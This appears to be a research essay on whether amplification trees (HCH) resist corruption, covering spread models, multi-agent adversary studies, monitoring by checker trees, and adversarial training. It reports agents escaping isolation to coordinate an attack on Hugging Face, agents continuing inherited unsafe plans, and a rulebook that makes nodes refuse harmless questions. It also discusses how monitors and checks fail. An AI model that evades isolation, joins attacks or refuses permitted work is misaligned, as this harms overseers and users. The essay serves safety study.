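The defender's first remedy was a rulebook that the person follows while producing the training examples. It could forbid unrestricted searches and require nodes to reply "I can't safely answer that" to questions about politics or decision theory (the theory of rational choice, which covers threats and bargains). The tree would refuse some harmless questions too, but the defender accepted this loss of ability for the sake of safety.

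One critic thought the rules might exclude too much. Moral and social progress is hard to separate from politics, so people would have to pursue it without the tree's help. They would also have to handle threats and offers from rivals without it, when good advice might matter most. The defender replied that politics could wait until the tree had helped to build a better system, but was less comfortable with putting off decision theory, which building that system would probably require. Another critic doubted that a trained model would always keep to the rules. If it met a situation with stronger reasons to break a rule than any in its training, the training examples would not settle what it should do.

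Rules about the tree's own searches also don't stop an outside adversary, such as a hostile AI system, from searching for a message that seems innocuous to the root but leads some node far below to ask a harmful question. The defender had imagined that no such adversary yet had access to the tree. That may be reasonable for an early research assistant working on its builders' own questions, but it excludes the kind of attack that security amplification is supposed to withstand.

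A second remedy was to keep messages short, which restricts what each node reads and, in the model, lowers *q*. But a corrupted child that needs several pages to win over its parent might use a single sentence to make the parent curious enough to ask for more. Suppose each short message has a 5 per cent chance of corrupting the parent. After one follow-up question, the total chance is 9.75 per cent, and *bq* for a node with ten children is 0.975, just under the threshold. A second follow-up raises *bq* to about 1.4. A limit on length therefore needs a limit on follow-up questions as well, even though parents also use these questions to expose bad answers.

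The third remedy was to have a second node read each node's working and remove the node from the tree if the working showed signs of corruption. This would roughly double the computation. If monitors catch a share *c* of corrupted nodes before their parents read the answers, *q* falls to *q*(1 − *c*), so a tree with *bq* at 2 needs monitors that catch more than half. But a monitor that is another copy of Hugh will share his weaknesses and read the same working. Saunders suggested that two AI systems could instead debate whether a question was too manipulative for a node to see. A critic answered that a debater wins by convincing the judge in whatever way works, so the judge would face the same danger as the node.

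According to the defender, Christiano expects deliberate safeguards to stay ahead as trees grow, because they use computing power more efficiently than harmful ideas that arise by accident. That seems right for accidents, but an outside adversary would also use its computing power deliberately.

### Patterns of thought that need no trigger

Another critic of HCH thought rare triggers were the wrong thing to worry about. If people pass messages to copies of themselves many times, the messages may settle into self-sustaining patterns. The critic called such a pattern an attractor, a set of texts where a person who reads one tends to write another from the set. For example, someone who reads a very sad message may write a sad reply, which makes the next reader sad as well.

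These patterns repair themselves. If one message is a little less gloomy than the last, the next writer may still drift back to the usual tone. A string of characters that hijacked its readers would be much more fragile, because one copying mistake could destroy it. The patterns that last in a tree would therefore probably look like exaggerated ordinary human thinking. The critic's candidates included a fixed way of framing a problem, an apparent solution that seems urgent to pass on, and a seductive conspiracy theory.

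Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each answer takes its style of reasoning from one sub-answer. At every level, 1 per cent of ordinary answers change to a bad pattern of reasoning, and 2 per cent of those in the bad pattern change back. About 4 per cent of answers are in the bad pattern after four levels and 26 per cent after 50, and the share approaches a third in the long run. This happens even though nobody has attacked the tree or stopped trying to help, because ideas that appeal to readers get passed on even if they are badly reasoned. The narrow tree that did better against corruption does slightly worse here because its answers pass through more levels.

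Attractors and triggers need different remedies. Eliminating every harmful trigger may be impossible, but triggers do little damage unless something searches for them. An attractor can arise without an adversary, but changing the instructions or the people may be enough to remove it. A monitor looking for sabotage would probably miss an attractor, since the nodes still mean well and their reasoning looks normal to a copy of the same person.

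One reply is that HCH is no worse than human research, because if long chains of human thought end in bad patterns, decades of alignment research will too. But a person remembers far more from one day to the next than a node can put in a message, and a research community contains people who think differently. The same participant suggested building the tree from several people, which would recover some of that variety.

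### Experiments with one hostile agent

Nobody has measured *q* in an HCH tree, but researchers have placed hostile agents among groups of language models. For *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms*, Nöther, Singla and Radanović (2025) built four small groups of agents, one each for planning trips, writing financial articles, developing software and debating questions. They told one agent to keep doing its normal job while manipulating another into a particular harmful action, such as asking the user for credit card details. Their benchmark, BAD-ACTS, contains 188 such actions. Each agent took a turn as the adversary, using the same model as the other agents. The researchers simulated the tools so that the attacks did no real damage.

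The adversary succeeded 25 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Larger models were often easier to manipulate than smaller ones from the same company. The table gives success rates for three of the seven models.

| Task | Who could talk to whom | GPT-4.1 | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | Everyone to everyone | 50% | 59% | 29% |
| Financial articles | Through a hierarchy | 47% | 43% | 38% |
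| Software | Only through a central agent | 28% | 42% | 39% |
| Debate | In a fixed order | 41% | 34% | 32% |

Nöther and colleagues concluded that hierarchical and centralised arrangements were safer for some models. But they used a different task for each arrangement, so the task may explain the difference. For the smallest model, travel planning was the safest of the four tasks.

They also tried two defences on four models. Adding a general warning to every agent's instructions changed the overall success rate by less than 6 per cent of its original value on three models and raised it by 22 per cent on the fourth. A guardian agent that read the other agents' messages to each other, and stopped the run if an agent seemed hostile, worked much better. It cut successful attacks by 24 per cent with GPT-4.1 and by 59 per cent with Mistral's model, and raised false alarms about 5 per cent of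 the time.

If a guardian reduced *q* by the same proportions in a tree with *bq* at 2, the smaller cut would leave *bq* at 1.5, still above the threshold, and the larger would bring it down to 0.8, below the threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per node, guardians would also stop about 556 sound nodes in the 11,111-node tree, so the tree would have to rerun those nodes rather than abandon the whole answer.

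These success rates don't directly estimate *q*, because an agent that sends one bad message has not necessarily turned against the group and may never influence another agent. But they are far above the one-in-ten limit for a tree with ten children per node, and the adversaries were ordinary models following a prompt.

### Does a hierarchy limit the damage?

Other experiments give conflicting results on whether hierarchies are safer. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which researchers inserted mistakes into agents' responses. Performance fell by 5.5 per cent in a hierarchy, and by 10.5 and 23.7 per cent in two other arrangements. Letting agents challenge each other's output, or adding an inspector to review it, recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the errors.

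*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. When messages between agents were faulty, a flat arrangement still completed 53 per cent of its tasks, compared with about 3 per cent for both a hierarchy and a simple sequence. The flat arrangement had an extra direct route to the final agent. The other two had only one route for evidence, so the task usually failed if that evidence was lost. The extra route helped much less when the fault occurred before the routes divided.

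The flat arrangement did little to reduce silent failures, meaning those that nobody noticed. In a matched set of runs, it failed 32 per cent of the time, and about half of those failures were silent. The other two arrangements failed about 95 per cent of the time, but fewer than a fifth of their failures were silent. Silent failures therefore made up about 17 per cent of runs in all three arrangements. The extra route mostly rescued runs that would have failed visibly, but a corrupted node would try to make its failure silent.

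The results may differ because the types of fault differ. A manager can overrule a subordinate's mistake but can't replace a report that never arrives. According to *ResMAS* (2026), groups of agents withstand random failures better as they gain members and communication links. But links also carry harmful messages, and the survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) finds that network structure, message routing and shared memory determine how fast a compromise spreads. A builder would therefore add connections to protect against random failure, but might remove them to protect against attack.

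*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) describes seven-agent networks, including trees, with one to six malicious agents placed at random or in key positions such as the root. On school-level arithmetic problems, the language models kept their consensus in most arrangements, even with six malicious agents. A majority vote would fail if those six gave the same wrong answer. A likely explanation is that an agent can redo an arithmetic problem itself, which a parent in HCH often can't do with the answers it receives.

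The position of the bad nodes matters as well as their number. In a tree where every node above the bottom reports the majority answer of its three children without error, an opponent must control two of the root's children, two children of each of those, and so on down to control the root. In a tree of depth *D*, that takes 2^*D* of the 3^*D* bottom nodes, which is 20 per cent at depth 4, 1.7 per cent at depth 10 and 0.03 per cent at depth 20. Errors scattered at random would have to affect about half of the bottom nodes to have the same effect in a deep tree.

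Hopkins and Li (2024), in *Adversarially-Robust Inference on Trees via Belief Propagation*, proved a similar contrast for a different kind of tree. The root has a hidden value of plus or minus one, each child copies its parent's value with occasional errors, and a program tries to work out the root's value from the bottom nodes. An adversary who can choose which bottom nodes to alter can hide the root's value by altering a share of them that shrinks exponentially as the tree gets deeper. If the adversary can alter only randomly chosen nodes, the program can tolerate a fixed share of altered nodes at any large depth, provided that children resemble their parents closely enough. For HCH, this suggests that a low average rate of corruption gives little assurance of safety if an opponent can choose where it occurs, for example by planting text in a source that only a few important nodes will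 read.

### Passing an idea from agent to agent

The spread model also assumes that a corrupted parent then corrupts its own parent. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of spread in *Mind Viruses*, using six agents working on a shared coding project. They gave one agent a belief and the urge to spread it, and let it act only by sending direct messages. A language model had rewritten the opening instructions over many generations, keeping the versions that spread best. The researchers counted another agent as infected only if, at the end, its memory file clearly promoted the belief.

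Beliefs spread much less when they had to pass through an intermediary. In one setup, the first agent could contact all the others. In another, it could contact only one, which could then contact the rest, and the messages usually failed at the second step. This is encouraging for a tree, since corruption from the bottom of the 11,111-node version must pass through four nodes in turn. But the researchers evolved those messages in the first setup, so messages evolved for longer chains might travel further.

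Harmful beliefs generally spread less well than benign ones such as a devotion to whales. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 were susceptible to a belief in AI supremacy, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were immune. A brief warning about self-propagating ideas protected agents almost completely, although warnings had barely helped in BAD-ACTS. Warnings probably worked better here because a message urging an agent to adopt a cause and recruit others is easy to recognise once described, whereas a request for a customer's card details can look like normal work.

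Papadopoulos and colleagues also noticed that messages about quite different beliefs developed the same themes, including consciousness, persistence and "resonance". This looks like an attractor shared by several models. But the researchers were selecting for messages that spread, so the result doesn't show that models would converge on these themes during ordinary work.

An agent may also take up a harmful plan because it seems to be work already under way. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 tasks that each offered a chance to break the rules. Agents starting afresh broke them in 0 to 5 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When they inherited a record of unsafe work in progress and were told to continue, they broke the rules in 40 to 95 per cent of cases. These rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the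 agents were simply asked to do the harmful thing.

In the spread model, *e* can be low while the chance of adopting someone else's harmful plan is high. Testing a node by itself is therefore a poor way to predict how it will behave after reading a corrupted answer. Wu and colleagues used a modified model to write the unsafe records and inserted them directly. They stressed that they had not observed a chain of agents corrupting one another unaided. A parent in HCH also receives a reply to its question, and it may find a reply easier to reject than text that looks like its own unfinished work.

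Both the tree and its safeguards depend on nodes communicating only through the tree. Wu and colleagues found that a common tool for testing coding agents ran supposedly separate sessions on a shared network, and the researchers used that network to send data between sessions. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had already found a way to exchange messages on a message board in a July 2026 incident. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already using the board when the attack began quickly took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned work, but joined to help their peers.

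These agents were not an HCH tree, since each had its own task, none had built-in parents or children, and none was supposed to combine the others' answers. Some took charge and delegated work, but any agent on the board could read what the others had posted. In a tree without such a board, a corrupted node can address only its parent and the children it consults. On a board with 1,200 readers, a message that persuades one reader in 600 gains two recruits, who can each post more messages.

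## Does the safety of the whole depend on the safety of every node?

In the models of spread above, harm starts in a corrupted node and travels to the root. A tree can also cause harm when every node means well. And it may stay safe with some corrupted nodes if the others can see what those nodes are doing.

### Good nodes in a bad organisation

A commenter on Christiano's post about security amplification wrote that meta-execution, in which no node reads the whole input, sounded like building a bureaucracy out of many well-behaved agents, and doubted that the bureaucracy would necessarily behave well. Christiano accepts the general point. He has written that his case for amplification isn't that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned, and that aligned agents can together carry out a search for something harmful.

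Suppose a delivery company asks a tree for a faster way to run its vans. Some nodes propose plans, others score them, and a program returns the plan with the highest score. One plan in a thousand saves time by making drivers skip their rest without any scorer noticing, and it scores higher than any sound plan. If the tree considers ten plans, it has a 1 per cent chance of returning a harmful one. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63 per cent, and with 5,000 it is over 99 per cent. A more thorough search makes a harmful result more likely, even though no node has turned against the company.

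Some defenders of HCH reply that companies and governments go wrong mainly because their members compete for money and power. Copies of one person share the same goals, so they would have less office politics, and some could watch for unintended harm. This is a good answer to concerns about rivalry, but it doesn't help with the delivery plan, which gets through because all the copies miss the same thing.

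Groups of language models show a similar pattern. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues compared single agents with teams in business scenarios. The teams' solutions were more effective on average but less ethical, and over repeated runs the teams also found the most effective and the least ethical solutions. Each agent had gone through alignment training, but such training is imperfect, so faults in single agents may explain part of the result. Still, we would expect this combination of better results and worse ethics from a group that searches more widely.

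### A computer made of nodes

Another critic argued that meta-execution is a general-purpose computer. A Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a table of rules for the next step. With enough time and tape, it can run any program. A tree can imitate one by keeping the tape behind one label and the head's position behind another. At each step, some node answers a question such as "Which rule applies to symbol [a] in state [b]?" with a single lookup, and no node has to know what the program does.

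An attacker could therefore write a text that leads the tree to run a program of the attacker's choosing, even though every node reads harmless pieces and handles them correctly. The critic compared this to return-oriented programming, an attack on ordinary software. In that attack, the attacker gains some control over the order in which a program runs its own instructions, and combines fragments of them to do something new without adding any code.

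It would be hard to prevent this by making the tree too simple to run arbitrary programs. Gwern's essay *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* collects systems that turned out to have this ability by accident, and argues that useful systems are hard to write without it.

Still, a system that can run any program doesn't have to run every program it is given. Hugh could work through a Turing machine with pencil and paper, but he would refuse if a stranger's letter told him to work through one and obey its output. The critic recognised that a particular tree might be unable to run arbitrary programs even though meta-execution in general can, and only suspected that any tree useful for general questions could run them too.

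But refusing requires some node to see what the text is for, and a node that is asked only which rule applies to [a] can't see that.

### Yudkowsky's challenge

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a similar picture to challenge amplification as a whole. In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a person who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the room gives sensible answers in Chinese that the person doesn't understand. Yudkowsky argued that if a whole can understand something that its parts don't, the whole may not share its parts' good intentions. Kind people who operate the parts of a Turing machine don't make its program kind, and even if they are allowed to depart from the rules, they can't tell when they should.

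Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that relies on calculus. He imagined agents who start out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stop working when that day ends. He asked how a large group of them could invent the technique without running an intelligent program that none of them understood. If none of them understood the technique, none could tell whether the group was using it for good or evil.

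He also considered a group that searches for whatever its members approve of. If the search becomes much more capable than the members, he expected it to find ways to manipulate them, because people are not secure systems. The delivery plan is a mild example of this, since the search found a gap in the scorers' judgment that no one was looking for.

Christiano replied that systems become unaligned only because of specific pressures, such as a search for whatever earns approval. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He agreed that if the combined agents did carry out a harmful search, the method would leave the original problem unsolved. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can break thinking into parts, and he hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

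His reply avoids the mistake of assuming that good parts make a good whole, but it requires the builder to show that no harmful search happens anywhere in the tree. When another critic accused him of claiming to have removed all such pressure, Christiano said removing it was a goal. He listed three sources that still worried him: methods that people run to stay competitive but cannot align, ideas that spread because they appeal to their readers, and harmful planning by nodes that go wrong at random or in particular situations. Only the third has to start with a corrupted node.

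### What it means for the whole to know more

If the danger is a process that no node understands, a builder could require the tree as a whole to understand it. Christiano tried to define this property in *Towards formalizing universality*. Roughly, a question-answering system is ascription universal if we would trust its answers over any beliefs we could reasonably ascribe to a simpler computation.

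To ascribe a belief to a computation is to infer the belief from what the computation does. If a chess program always avoids a certain line of play, we might say it believes that the line loses, even if the program contains no such sentence. For the question-answering system itself, Christiano uses the simpler method of asking it what it believes.

He then had to decide when one set of beliefs is better than another. He couldn't require it to be more accurate on every point, because even a badly informed guesser is sometimes lucky. Of two programs that give opposite answers to an unsolved yes-or-no problem, one is right without having any good reason. He therefore defined "better" by what we would trust. Let E stand for our own expectations, *T*(*X*) for the tree's estimate of some quantity *X*, and *I* for any information about the estimates of the tree and of the part we are worried about.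 The tree dominates the part if, for every *X* and every suitable *I*,

E[*X* | *I*] = E[*T*(*X*) | *I*]

Suppose a subtree recommends a new chemical. The tree estimates that it will make ten people ill, but the subtree's behaviour makes sense only if it expects 1,000. The tree passes this test if we would still expect ten after learning both figures. It fails if the figure of 1,000 would change our minds, because the subtree then has relevant knowledge that the tree lacks.

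No fixed system can dominate every computation, since someone can always build a more complex computation. Christiano therefore allowed the system to grow with the computation it has to understand, and hoped it would need only slightly more power than that computation. For HCH, he wanted a tree with some fixed multiple of another tree's budget to dominate the smaller tree.

### Using a tree to check a tree

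In 2019, Christiano proposed using this property to protect HCH from harmful processes inside it. A filtered tree works out an answer as usual, asking other filtered trees its sub-questions. Before it releases the answer, a check examines the transcript of all the questions and answers behind it. The check treats the transcript as untrusted and asks a filtered tree for the best argument that something in it is harmful. It then asks whether, given that argument, the transcript is a problem. If at least two of three such checks find a problem, the tree returns a blank symbol instead of the answer.

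Christiano reasoned that if a group of nodes is trying to break the tree, its work should reflect some knowledge of why the attempt might succeed. Checkers who know everything the group knows can use that knowledge against it. In one of his examples, a computation proposes a computer design with a hidden back door. If the back door would let an attacker in, a universal system would also know about it.

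The three checks can reduce the risk from random failures. Suppose a tree turns harmful with probability *e*, and each check takes *k* times as much work, so that it turns harmful with probability *ke*. If the checks fail independently, at least two of the three turn harmful with probability about 3*k*²*e*². Harmful answers get through at most that often, provided that sound checks always spot the problem. With *k* at ten and *e* at one in a million, this limit is 3 in 10 billion. For the same *k*, it is lower than the risk without checks whenever *e* is below about 1 in 300. The checks also answer yes or no, so a program can count their votes, which it couldn't always do when three agents each proposed a plan.

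### A corrupted node near the root

In the 11,111-node tree, a corrupted node just below the root directs a subtree of 1,111 nodes, including itself. The other 10,000 nodes outnumber that subtree nine to one, so they might be able to understand everything it worked out. A corrupted root directs all 11,111 nodes, so the tree has no larger group to check them. A separate tree, perhaps of 100,000 nodes, then has to do the checking, and a program has to apply its verdict without asking the root.

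A larger check may still lack the information it needs, because a transcript contains only what nodes wrote, not what they thought. A corrupted node near the root could ask only honest sub-questions and then change one line of a long strategy for reasons it never writes down. If the change is obviously harmful, the checkers can judge the strategy itself. Otherwise, they have to infer a person's private knowledge from the text.

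Christiano suggested giving a tree interpretability tools, which reveal something about a network's internal workings, so that it could learn what a trained model was computing. But he thought none of his practical designs would plausibly be universal without further mechanisms.

### Corrupted checkers

A vote among checkers can deal with rare random failures. An attack is harder to stop, because the transcript may contain the text that corrupted the original nodes. If that text corrupts 90 per cent of readers and three checkers read it directly, it will corrupt at least two of them 97 per cent of the time.

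Universality can't solve this by itself. Christiano's definition takes a system's beliefs from its answers, so a checker that sees the plot and lies about it doesn't count as knowing about it. A tree whose checkers lie this way is not universal. Universality describes what a working check would be like, but the builder still has to keep the check working.

Christiano did not expect any of his designs to be universal if people could read arbitrary inputs, because some inputs would probably make those people behave badly. He imagined limiting each person to a small set of inputs, as with the low-bandwidth overseer. He thought further protection might still be necessary, because a team can behave badly on strange inputs even if no member has read anything strange.

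The limit also conflicts with the definition, because restricted nodes lose some of what people know, so we would not trust a tree of them over ourselves on every question. Christiano suggested judging the tree from the standpoint of someone who also lacks that knowledge. When a commenter asked why anyone should rely on this weaker standpoint, Christiano gave the example of learning that a person who knows little chemistry would expect an AI system to do well. The system might still cause a disaster that a chemist would foresee, but he thought that learning this should be reassuring overall. That seems reasonable for accidents, but an adversary who knew more chemistry could deliberately exploit what that person doesn't know.

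He also hoped to defeat attacks with small checks. If well-meaning nodes make up most of the tree, the harmful process can occupy only part of it, and a check might be too small for the same process to develop. For example, if a self-sustaining conspiracy theory needs 1,000 nodes to develop, a check of 100 nodes could examine it without recreating it. But a message that corrupts anyone who reads it needs only one reader, so it can corrupt a check of any size.

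The argument works best when knowledge of the attack exists somewhere inside the tree. If a node copies a strange string from a search result, it may not know what the string does, and that knowledge may exist only in the outside system that found it. Christiano recognised that someone who tries many computations may find one that tricks the tree. He therefore required the tree to dominate the whole process, including the search. The tree cannot do this if the adversary has far more computing power.

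### What nobody has yet made precise

Christiano called his definition preliminary. Its least formal part is what counts as a "reasonable" way to ascribe beliefs. One commenter argued that an agent's behaviour doesn't determine its beliefs unless we make assumptions about how the agent departs from perfect rationality. Another pointed out that the equation fails if we have just thought of a random number, because the tree can't know it. Christiano agreed that his definition required the tree to know every particular fact we know, and said he would like a version that relaxed this requirement.

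In *Nuances with ascription universality*, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, described a different gap. Suppose a builder replaces a deceptive system with a table listing the system's output for every input. The table doesn't think, so it has no hidden beliefs to find, yet it gives the same harmful answers. Distillation could produce something similar, with the deceptive reasoning happening only during training. Christiano replied that the requirement should apply to the training process that produced the table. This closes the gap in principle, but checkers must then understand the entire training run as well as the finished model.

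Later writers mostly clarified the idea rather than completing it. A detailed 2020 explanation presented universality as an open problem and Christiano's equation as a partial solution, and noted that almost nobody had discussed either. A 2021 attempt replaced the word "belief" with a notion of information that shapes a system's actions. In its example, a trusted welfare team decides to turn everyone's skin blue because its own measures of welfare favour this, and a filter with access to health records and literature finds reasons to stop. The writer admitted that nobody had formally defined the filter, and left open what would make a transcript "problematic". One reader asked how the scheme improved on telling human overseers to be cautious.

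### Training the model for the worst case

A builder could instead accept that the human nodes are insecure and concentrate on securing the distilled model, since users and attackers interact only with that. The main method is adversarial training, in which an adversary (who may be a person or another model) searches for inputs that make the model behave unacceptably, and further training on those inputs corrects it. Hubinger discusses Christiano's version in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*.

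If this worked, it would remove the weaknesses that the model had copied from Hugh. Unlike Christiano's security amplification, it would also remove faults that distillation had added. No human would have to read an attacker's text once the model was in use, but during training people would still read their assistants' answers, and a corrupted one could mislead them.

The builder also needs someone to decide what counts as unacceptable. If an input corrupts Hugh, his reply to it is useless as a training example. But a judge may not need to read that input, because they can often recognise sabotage from the reply alone, and a refusal is usually acceptable even when a better answer exists.

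Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) studied adversarial training using a task in which a language model continued stories and any continuation that introduced an injury stood in for a catastrophe. As Daniel Ziegler explained in episode 17 of the AXRP podcast (2022), the team left the story generator unchanged and trained a separate classifier to check its output. To get a safe continuation, they could keep drawing samples until the classifier accepted one. A builder could put a similar filter on a distilled model. But most people can spot an injury in a story, while the harm in a plan from a large tree may depend on facts that only the tree has worked out, in which case the classifier would need something close to universality.

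Adversarial training also assumes that the adversary can find the bad inputs. Suppose a model has 1,000 separate weaknesses and the adversary has a 99 per cent chance of finding each one. On average it will miss ten, and its chance of finding all 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. If the weaknesses fall into 20 kinds, and training on one example fixes the whole kind, a 99 per cent chance of finding each kind gives an 82 per cent chance of removing every weakness. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on how well each correction carries over to similar inputs.

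Making the model more capable may not help enough. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that even superhuman game-playing systems, such as AlphaZero, are highly vulnerable to adversarial attack. It disputes the assumption, often made by safety researchers, that systems would naturally become more resistant to attack as they grew more capable. Worst-case behaviour may therefore continue to lag behind average performance.

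Some bad inputs are too hard for anyone to produce in advance. For example, a model might behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048. Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe such a situation instead of constructing it, and using interpretability tools to predict what the model would do. The descriptions need limits, because no model could behave acceptably in "a situation where the model kills everyone".

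The search might be easier if it only had to find cases where the model deliberately works against its users. One reviewer of Christiano's proposal thought these cases might form a more natural category than all the inputs that cause mistakes, so that an adversary could recognise them without examining every input. The reviewer considered this a question for experiments, but warned that even success in every test would not rule out a trigger, like the factors of RSA-2048, that nobody had thought to describe.
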